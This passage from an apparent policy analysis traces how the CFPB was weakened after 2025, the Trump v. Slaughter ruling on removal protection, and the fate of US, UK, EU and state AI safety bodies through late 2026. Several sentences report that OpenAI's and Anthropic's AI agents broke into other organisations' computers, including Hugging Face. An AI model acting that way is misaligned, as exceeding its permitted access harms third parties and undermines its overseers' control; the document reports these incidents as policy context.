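Trump dismissed the bureau's Biden-appointed director, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025. A week later Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, became acting director. The bureau's founders had tried to keep it separate from that office. Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown* (2026) recounts that the bureau's staff received an order in February 2025 to stop all work, and that the administration later tried to dismiss up to 90% of them. Vought told the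 Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the coming quarter. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve, which was running at a loss, had no earnings to pass on to the bureau. A district judge rejected that argument at the end of the year.

The employees' union sued to stop the layoffs, and the case was still unresolved in late 2026. By July, the federal appeals court in Washington had sent the dispute back to the district court while keeping the appeal open (Ballard Spahr, *Mortgage Banking Update*, 2026). The union and the bureau then agreed to ask for a pause so that Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for director, could review the plans if the Senate confirmed him (Mondaq, *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Vought's time as acting director was due to end in early August (Williams, *CFPB's Vought testifies for the first time before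 leaving*, 2026).

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, gave the fullest account of the bureau's condition in its December 2026 report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. It found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau had begun one new case since changing its priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40% of its staff had retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. A new plan would cut the workforce by 67%, but litigation was still delaying it.

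The bureau's leaders defend the change, and told GAO that they wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of the bureau's legal authority. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026) describes their report to Congress, in which they say they now concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. They also ended 16 orders against companies, most of which had already paid what they owed.

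Hostile leaders can use an agency as well as idle it. Mondaq counted 20 rulemakings on the bureau's agenda, many of them deregulatory, and found that the layoff plan would keep 125 people in the division that writes rules. A later director who disagrees with those rules will have to repeat the whole rulemaking procedure to replace them. Opponents who control an agency may therefore prefer to keep it rather than close it. The insurance theory focuses on the threat of abolition and neglect, and tends to leave out this possibility.

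### Trump v. Slaughter

*Seila Law* covered agencies with one head. It left in place the 1935 ruling in *Humphrey's Executor*, which protected members of commissions such as the FTC. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the causes for removal listed in the statute and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

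In May he did the same to the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). A district judge reinstated them in June, and the Supreme Court suspended that order in July. One of the two Republicans left in August, so only one commissioner remained on a body Congress had designed for five. The administration also asked Congress to move the commission's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, the successor to the department where Nixon had wanted to put it in 1972.

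In *Trump v. Slaughter* (September 2025), the Supreme Court let Slaughter's dismissal take effect while it considered her case. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, objecting that the majority was using temporary rulings to give the president control of independent agencies.

The Supreme Court issued its final decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Six justices held that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to him and be removable at will. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and the Court treated all three as executive work.

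The Court kept one observation from *Humphrey's Executor*, that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" may fall outside the rule. A body that only investigates and reports to Congress might qualify. The Court overruled whatever else remained of the case. It left open whether judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court can keep their protection. It also left the Federal Reserve outside the ruling because of its distinct history. On the same day, it refused to let Trump remove one of the Fed's governors, in a decision that *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls narrow.

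The judgment decides the fate of only one commission, but its reasoning extends well beyond it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of "dozens" of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent gives the same rough number, citing the CPSC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as examples. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but pointed out that some bodies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, had never had a removal clause. Only custom had kept presidents from firing their members, and he expected that custom to end too.

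Sotomayor argues that the other devices for insulating agencies depended on removal protection. Without it, a president can get around a party-balance rule by dismissing every member from the other party and leaving the seats empty. He can also end a seven-year term in its first month. When she wrote, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans.

### A risk that all agencies share

The insurance theory takes the constitutional rules as given, but a court ruling can change those rules and remove one kind of protection from every agency at once.

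Suppose a coalition has given ten agencies removal clauses, and each clause has a 10% chance of failing within twenty years. If Congress would have to repeal each clause separately, for unrelated reasons, the coalition can expect to lose one, and the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. If the 10% is instead the chance that a single court ruling strikes down all ten, the expected loss is still one, but the chance of losing all ten is 10%. Adding removal clauses to more agencies does not protect against such a ruling. The coalition would do better to give each agency several protections that rest on different legal foundations.

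The statistical studies of agency lifetimes could not have measured this danger, because *Humphrey's Executor* was settled law for nearly all the period that Lewis studied. His estimates show how long agencies with fixed terms or party balance lasted when the law also protected their members from removal, and they may overstate how long such agencies created after 2026 will last.

Veto points now work against the agency's founders. Congress cannot restore the FTC's removal clause by passing it again, because that would take a constitutional amendment or a Court willing to overrule *Slaughter*. Congress could take back some of the commission's powers, but Gorsuch notes that a president would probably veto the bill. Recovering powers that a simple majority once gave away may therefore require two-thirds of both chambers.

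The founders may end up worse off than if they had never insulated the agency. Gorsuch and Sotomayor, who disagree about the result, both think Congress may have given commissions such broad powers because it believed presidents would not control them. The Court removed the protection but left the powers in place. A coalition that had expected direct presidential control might have delegated less.

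In *Slaughter*, independent judges cancelled a central term of an old political bargain, although Landes and Posner had supposed that such judges would enforce these bargains against new politicians. Elections also affect who sits on the Court, and Trump had appointed three of the six justices in the majority. An agency's opponents can therefore weaken its protection by winning elections and filling seats on the Court, without passing a law about the agency.

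Insulation that lasts for decades can still be worthwhile, even if it is later undone. *Humphrey's Executor* stood for 91 years, and the CPSC's founders benefited from their removal clause for more than half a century. The CFPB's founders benefited much less. Their clause lasted ten years, and in that time it kept a director they favoured in office under a hostile president for only ten months.

### Which devices still work

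A president acting alone still cannot lawfully abolish an agency created by statute. Duties written into the statute also retain some force, and a judge used them to block the layoffs at the CFPB. These duties may even have gained force, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A new head will find it harder to reinterpret a mandate, although a head friendly to the agency faces the same obstacle. Notice and comment and court review still apply to new rules.

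Other protections have weakened. In 2025, Trump extended White House review of draft rules to many independent agencies. In 2026, as Gorsuch mentions, the government made it easier to dismiss people in tens of thousands more posts. That makes it less useful for departing appointees to hand powers to civil servants, a tactic Feinstein and Nou found them using.

The Congressional Research Service suggests two ways to insulate a commission without limiting the president's power to dismiss its members. Congress could require a minimum number of members for the commission to act, which would give the Senate some leverage because it can refuse to fill vacancies. Congress could also require a supermajority vote. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, requiring four votes for any decision would give the minority a veto. The requirement would have to be based on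 all five seats, including vacant ones, or the president could avoid it by dismissing the minority members.

Both substitutes can only stop an agency from acting, so their value depends on what happens when it doesn't act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a reactor before anyone can build it. A president who wants more reactors needs a working commission, so a minority with a veto can bargain over safety conditions. The CFPB protects people mostly by examining and suing companies. A president who wants less of that would be happy with a bureau that didn't have enough votes to act.

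State enforcement may be the most useful device left for agencies of the second kind, since no president can dismiss a state attorney general. Ballard Spahr's update lists a New Jersey enforcement statement against "junk fees" and an Illinois law on short-term credit, both from the summer of 2026. But protection then varies by state, and GAO found that the bureau had withdrawn from joint enforcement with the states.

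### Does insulation leave an agency without friends?

Legislators defend agencies that can do something for them. Moe observed that they like being able to intervene for particular constituents, and a committee that sets an agency's budget has a reason to care about its work. On this view, the CFPB's founders insulated it so thoroughly that few politicians had a reason to protect it, because legislators had little ability to intervene for constituents or control its budget. The bureau's independence also let opponents attack its director as unaccountable without defending the lenders he was suing.

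Attacks on less insulated agencies in 2025 count against the idea that insulation itself provokes attacks. The Trump administration dismantled the Agency for International Development and cut the Department of Education's staff by about half, although the president could fire the heads of both at will and both depended on annual appropriations. Hostility to an agency's mission seems to have mattered more than its design. And if founders insulate the agencies they expect opponents to hate, insulated agencies would be attacked more often even if insulation had no effect.

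The bureau had some supporters, but perhaps not the ones it needed. Consumers, its main beneficiaries, are numerous but barely organised, and the union that has delayed the layoffs represents the bureau's own employees. Mortgage lenders need an interest-rate benchmark that the bureau publishes, because it helps determine which rules apply to a loan. One of the planned rules covers how to calculate that benchmark in an emergency. Lenders therefore have a reason to keep the service running, but not to want more examinations or lawsuits. In Patashnik's terms, the reform prompted some investments but did not change who opposed it.

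Defenders of insulation reply that most insulated agencies still exist, including the FTC, the NLRB, the CPSC and the CFPB. This point has some weight, even though each has lost much of its independence. A surviving agency keeps its statute and its powers, so a sympathetic president could revive it without a vote in Congress on its mandate. After *Slaughter*, that president could also replace its leaders on the first day. Recovery would still take years at the CFPB, which had lost 679 employees by July 2026, and by then some of the cases it dropped will be too old to bring again.

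## AI safety bodies since 2023: how they were set up and what became of them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the British and American governments had each set up a body to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. The European Commission created its own office in early 2024, and California and New York passed laws in 2025. The two national governments and the Commission used existing executive powers instead of waiting for new legislation, which was quick but gave the new bodies few of the protections that the CFPB's designers had written into law.

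### The American institute, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, told developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Two days later, during an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress passed no law to create the institute and, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, still had not formally authorised it in June 2026.

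The US AI Safety Institute could not demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing one. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it examine new models before and after release, and NIST lists two pre-release tests that the institute carried out with its British counterpart.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

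The new mission kept much of the testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also gained tasks more related to trade and rivalry, which were to assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and to defend American companies against what the department considered unnecessary regulation abroad. By March 2026, CAISI had five focus areas, according to slides its chief of staff presented for NIST (2026). The first was the spread of AI through the American economy, two concerned security, and none used the word "safety".

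### Money, directors and publications

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

Its work grew in the meantime. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a scheme under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order bars the use of the scheme as a compulsory licence. The government can therefore examine a model only if the developer agrees.

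The centre also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while still running NIST, and by November the centre had no permanent director.

The Associated Press reported that month that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its safety reports on particular systems had stopped appearing. Taken literally, the first claim is too broad. NIST's list includes a 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and an item on its successor, which came out in mid-August. It also includes a guide to preparing for incidents during training and testing, which the centre issued after its latest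 change of name. That guide is for developers and gives the public no results for particular American models.

### A third name and a closer tie to the White House

The latest name came from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", except in statutory documents. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order for now gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The centre's tasks are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards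 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

A change in who supervises the staff may matter more. In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

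Two former officials, speaking anonymously, later told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details remain uncertain. Critics feared that political staff could soften or hold back findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

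The centre is a unit of NIST, the director of NIST currently runs it, and no statute stops the administration from renaming it again. The Associated Press misleadingly calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, on his social media platform. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant human direction, had broken into other organisations' computers. Five days before the announcement, leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal testing, outside audits and oversight by company boards.

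The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials who already hold other posts. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* names three other members, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. The FTC's commissioners had lost their removal protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* that June. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

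The Super Intelligence Force's main job is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the federal government should play. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says it will also study how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could better use its existing powers to respond. It is not a regulator. Its charter allows for an extension or for another body to take over the work, so it may not outlast its report.

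### Bills to write the centre into law

By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Several would codify CAISI, giving it a basis in statute that no commerce secretary could remove alone. The bills that name a sum would only authorise it, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

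The Senate's version is the Future of AI Innovation Act. Two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, introduced it on 26 February 2026 with two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. According to MeriTalk, an earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but went no further. The bill would write the centre into law, make it easier for the government to hire AI experts, and have NIST develop ways of testing AI systems by simulated attack. The resulting standards would be voluntary.

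In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. It would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, which was more disputed. States could still apply general laws to AI and regulate models already in use.

Obernolte also had a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, which covered the centre but not the states. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called this amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew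 what the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

Nobody on the committee seems to have defended the lower figure on its merits. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more money but worried that it could endanger the bill later. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million. In July Kratsios told the committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", because the people it needs can earn far more at private companies. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Obernolte used the incident to argue that the centre's work was urgent. By August OpenAI had also asked for more money and support for the centre, the Associated Press reported.

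On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to the larger draft. It would require the biggest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It would also go well beyond voluntary testing by letting the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

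### The midterm elections and the last weeks of the old Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though the question also covers people angry mainly about electricity bills or a nearby building site.

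None of the bills to codify the centre had become law by the start of December. Any that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to lock in weak AI regulation", 2026), Obernolte hoped to pass his summer bill before the Democrats took over. The funding it reports for the centre, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, matches that in the Great American AI Act.

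He had little time. Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026) reported that Congress had three working weeks left after Thanksgiving, with the annual defence bill unfinished and government funding due to run out on 11 December. Members often attach other measures to the defence bill, but the AI provisions that House leaders of both parties supported concerned exports of advanced chips to China. Crowell & Moring also singled out chip exports as a subject on which the outgoing Congress might still act.

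The partnership behind the House bills was also under strain. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

The parties continued to cooperate. On 19 November, 26 House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to work on legislation and to brief Congress quickly after incidents. Seven were Republicans, a number Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, found surprising given the White House's opposition to strict regulation. In the Senate, Cantwell had published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, which would require developers to report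 safety incidents promptly. As the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, she is presumably in line to lead it. Democrats had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming House chairs opposed one because it would take work from their committees.

Some newer proposals would give the work to someone other than CAISSI:

- The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could go ahead if it missed its deadline.
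- The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI. Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* explains that the board could recommend changes but not enforce them.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, has proposed an independent safety agency.

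Trump can veto any of these, and a Senate majority of 56 is short of the 60 votes that most bills need.

### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a regulator called the Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

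SB 53 therefore gave the job of receiving reports to an existing office. It created one new body, a consortium to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers, but that part of the law depended on funding from the legislature. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, won a seat in Congress in November 2026.

New York created an AI oversight office in its Department of Financial Services through the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, one of which added the office. The office is to assess large frontier developers and publish a yearly report. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The department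 already supervises banks and insurers, and gets most of its money by charging the companies it oversees.

The federal bills could still undo parts of these laws. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states from issuing their own rules on developing frontier models, whereas Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would preserve any state law stricter than the federal one.

### The British institute

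The UK AI Security Institute began in April 2023 as a task force, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government gave it an initial £100 million. At the Bletchley summit that November, it became the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament passed no law to create it. It tests models and does research, but developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release.

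Labour kept the UK's AI Safety Institute after winning the July 2024 election. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate to turn it into a body at arm's length from ministers, but the government introduced no such bill in 2025. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

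Funding for the UK AI Security Institute has held up better than funding for its American counterpart, CAISI. If CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget, the UK institute receives around $80 million a year.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office by a decision of January 2024, while the EU was completing the AI Act. The Commission had proposed this regulation in 2021, and negotiators had since extended it to cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission funds the office, which is part of its department for digital policy and has no separate legal personality or board.

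The AI Office has the strongest powers of all these bodies over the companies that build frontier models. The AI Act gives these powers to the Commission, which uses them through the office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect in August 2026.

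The Commission could reorganise the office by another internal decision, but it could give up the enforcement duties only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments amended the regulation on a proposal from the Commission.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Funding | Protections | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | $10 million in fiscal 2026, set yearly by Congress | No founding statute; the administration fired one director within days | Acting head; staff reportedly answering to the White House; bills to codify it not passed |
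| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement and charter, 2026 | Members hold other government posts | None in statute; 120-day charter that may be extended | Preparing its report |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision, 2023 | About $80 million a year, from its department's budget | No founding statute | Operating; kept by Labour and renamed in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024; enforces the AI Act | Commission budget | Enforcement duties set by a regulation; the office itself has no separate status | Operating; enforcement powers in force since August 2026 |
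| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | State law, signed in 2025 | Department funded mostly by charges on companies | Creation by statute | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's CalCompute consortium | State law, 2025 | Depends on money from the legislature | Creation by statute | Plan for the cluster due by 1 January 2027 if funded |

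## What the theories predict for AI safety bodies

The American and British AI safety institutes and the European AI Office were all created within fourteen months of ChatGPT's release, when politicians were unusually willing to act on AI. Moe, Horn, de Figueiredo and Patashnik built their theories on other agencies, so any prediction for these bodies is an inference from their arguments.

### Attention windows

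Downs (1972) argues in *Up and down with ecology* that the American public rarely focuses on one domestic problem for long, even a serious one. His "issue-attention cycle" begins when only specialists are worried about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which at first assumes the government can solve the problem quickly. Enthusiasm fades as people learn what a solution would cost, and other problems replace it in the news. The original problem often remains largely unsolved.

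*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by the political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, found that organisational activity peaks with public concern or immediately afterwards. New agencies therefore tend to appear when people are alarmed but may not yet have considered the costs.

Alarm about a problem often produces no law. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argued that major change usually happens only when, at the same time, people see a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood or balance of power favours action. Kingdon called this short period a policy window, and thought that advocates without a proposal usually miss it.

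This helps explain why the EU legislated during the alarm of 2023 and the United States did not. The EU already had a draft regulation that negotiators could extend. In Washington, no detailed bill on frontier models had broad support, but officials could set up a testing unit inside an existing department themselves. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in 2026, Congress had several bills to choose from.

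Attention to AI has not faded as Downs's cycle would suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models, and November's exit poll was consistent with that result. Each new incident can create another opportunity to change policy. A body founded during one alarm may therefore have to get through quiet years and then face new scrutiny during the next alarm.

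### Why the American institute began without protection

The Biden administration created its AI safety institute through a decision inside the Commerce Department, although Moe's theory implies that it should have used a statute. Republicans controlled the House in 2023, so a statute would have required Republican votes and months of bargaining. For three weeks that October, the House also had no Speaker and could pass no bills. Acting through the department avoided these obstacles and left the institute under presidential direction, which Moe says presidents prefer.

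The US AI Safety Institute was created by executive decision, but its supporters later tried to establish it in law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to do this in 2024. That October, more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass such a law before the end of the year. As the insurance theory would predict, the request came two weeks before an election that could put the founders' opponents in office. Congress did not act on it.

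De Figueiredo's model doesn't cover this outcome, because it assumes that a group in power can insulate a programme whenever it accepts the drawbacks. Biden's coalition lacked the votes to do so. The institute's weak design is therefore poor evidence that its founders felt secure in power.

### What opponents asked for

Once supporters legislate, Moe expects opponents to demand a design that weakens the agency. California fits this prediction well, since the regulator proposed in SB 1047 was dropped and SB 53 sent incident reports to an existing emergency office. New York fits less well. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with the governor cut both figures by 90 percent but added the oversight office.

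Federal opponents have concentrated on keeping the government's powers over developers voluntary. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The June order rules out compulsory licensing, but according to Lennett the May draft already did too, so that clause is not evidence that the campaign succeeded. There is better evidence of a concession on timing. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners, and the final order gave it 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this as a compromise between officials who put national security first and officials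 who opposed regulation.

Opponents of OSHA and the CPSC asked for procedures that would slow the agencies down. Opponents of an AI safety body have less need for such procedures if it can test a model only with the developer's consent, because a developer that dislikes the process can decline to take part. Moe's theory therefore implies that appeals, required cost studies and similar burdens will appear if Congress gives an AI body compulsory powers. The FRONTIER Act includes audits and emergency suspensions, so the prediction can be checked against that bill.

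### Tolerance between the parties

De Figueiredo predicts that weak groups will insulate their programmes and that evenly matched parties may tolerate each other's programmes. The people most worried about catastrophic AI risks are a weak group in his sense, since no party has governed mainly on their behalf. The theory therefore predicts that they would accept rigid protections if they got the chance. Proposals for an independent safety agency are consistent with this prediction, but it remains untested because these people have not yet had the votes to enact one.

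There is more evidence about tolerance, since Labour kept an institute that the Conservatives had founded and Trump kept one that Biden had founded. In the worked example, each programme brought its supporters a gain of 10 a term and its opponents a loss of 4, and evenly matched groups tolerated each other's programmes only if δ, the weight they give to the next term, was at least 0.57. If opponents lose only 1, a δ of about 0.18 is enough. A small body that tests models by agreement does its opponents very little harm, so they should tolerate it readily.

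If a body gains the power to stop a model's release, its opponents' loss may rise from 1 to 8, and tolerating the body would then require a δ of 0.89. A body with stronger powers would therefore need insulation more than the present institutes do.

The model requires that fear of retaliation kept the institutes open, and neither case shows that it did. Trump's officials found their own uses for the American institute, and Labour may have agreed with the Conservatives that testing was needed. Indifference or agreement would keep an institute open just as a truce between the parties would, and each country has had only one change of party in government since its institute opened.

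The lame-duck session of late 2026 offers a different test, because Republicans know they are about to lose both chambers. Obernolte reportedly hopes to pass his bill before January, as the insurance theory would predict. But Republicans have less reason to hurry than a party that has also lost the presidency, because Trump can veto the Democrats' bills until January 2029. The Democrats are far from the two-thirds majorities needed to override him, and Lewis's findings suggest that they will have to give him some of the control he wants over any new agency.

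### What survival under a new name proves

The Trump administration could legally have closed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 but renamed it instead. Its primary role appeared more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The second renaming, in 2026, is not evidence of hostility to the body, because the order behind it applied to the whole executive branch. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office that November, and its programmes continued without interruption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

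Three years of survival is at most weak evidence for any of the theories. Under Lewis's formula, an agency created by executive action, with a single head and no protections, has an 80% chance of lasting that long. Even if a president from the other party had raised the risk by 65% throughout, the chance would be about 69%.

The change in the institute's mission is more informative. Moe expects whoever holds authority to redirect an unprotected agency, and the administration did so quickly. This only partly supports Moe, because an administration that saw the institute as an enemy's weapon could have ended the testing of American models altogether, and this one kept the agreements under which that testing happens. Patashnik's theory also fits reasonably well, since erosion more typically involves gradual change than sudden closure.

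The American institute's survival counts somewhat against a strict reading of Horn, who would not expect an agency to last long without a constituency willing to support it. But he could reply that it had one, since OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for a permanent institute. The British institute is harder for him to explain, because it has a much larger budget than the American one but no statute and no industry that clearly depends on it. Agreement between the main parties seems a simpler explanation for the British case.

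Lewis's estimates, which come from agencies created between 1946 and 1997, apply only partly to AI safety bodies. By his formula, an executive-created agency that has already lasted three years has a 61% chance of reaching ten, compared with 71% for one created by statute. A statute would probably improve the American centre's chances too, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Lewis took his agencies from a government manual that may omit small units like the centre, which sits inside NIST, and he excluded advisory and research bodies, which the centre partly resembles. Congress would also be adding the statute several years after the centre was founded. His figures for fixed terms and party balance are even less useful because *Trump v. Slaughter* removed the dismissal rules behind them.

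The finding that an agency's risk peaks during its first dozen years may transfer better, because the explanations for it don't depend on removal protection. For the American centre, the dangerous period would last until about 2035. None of these numbers applies to the EU office. The British study of public bodies is a closer guide to the British institute, but it covered only bodies at arm's length from ministers, and its main finding is about regulators, while the institute isn't a regulator.

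### Who might come to defend these bodies

Horn and Patashnik both argue that an agency's durability depends on people outside it. The public is unlikely to fill that role under either theory, because most people who tell pollsters they want safer AI will never deal with a testing centre.

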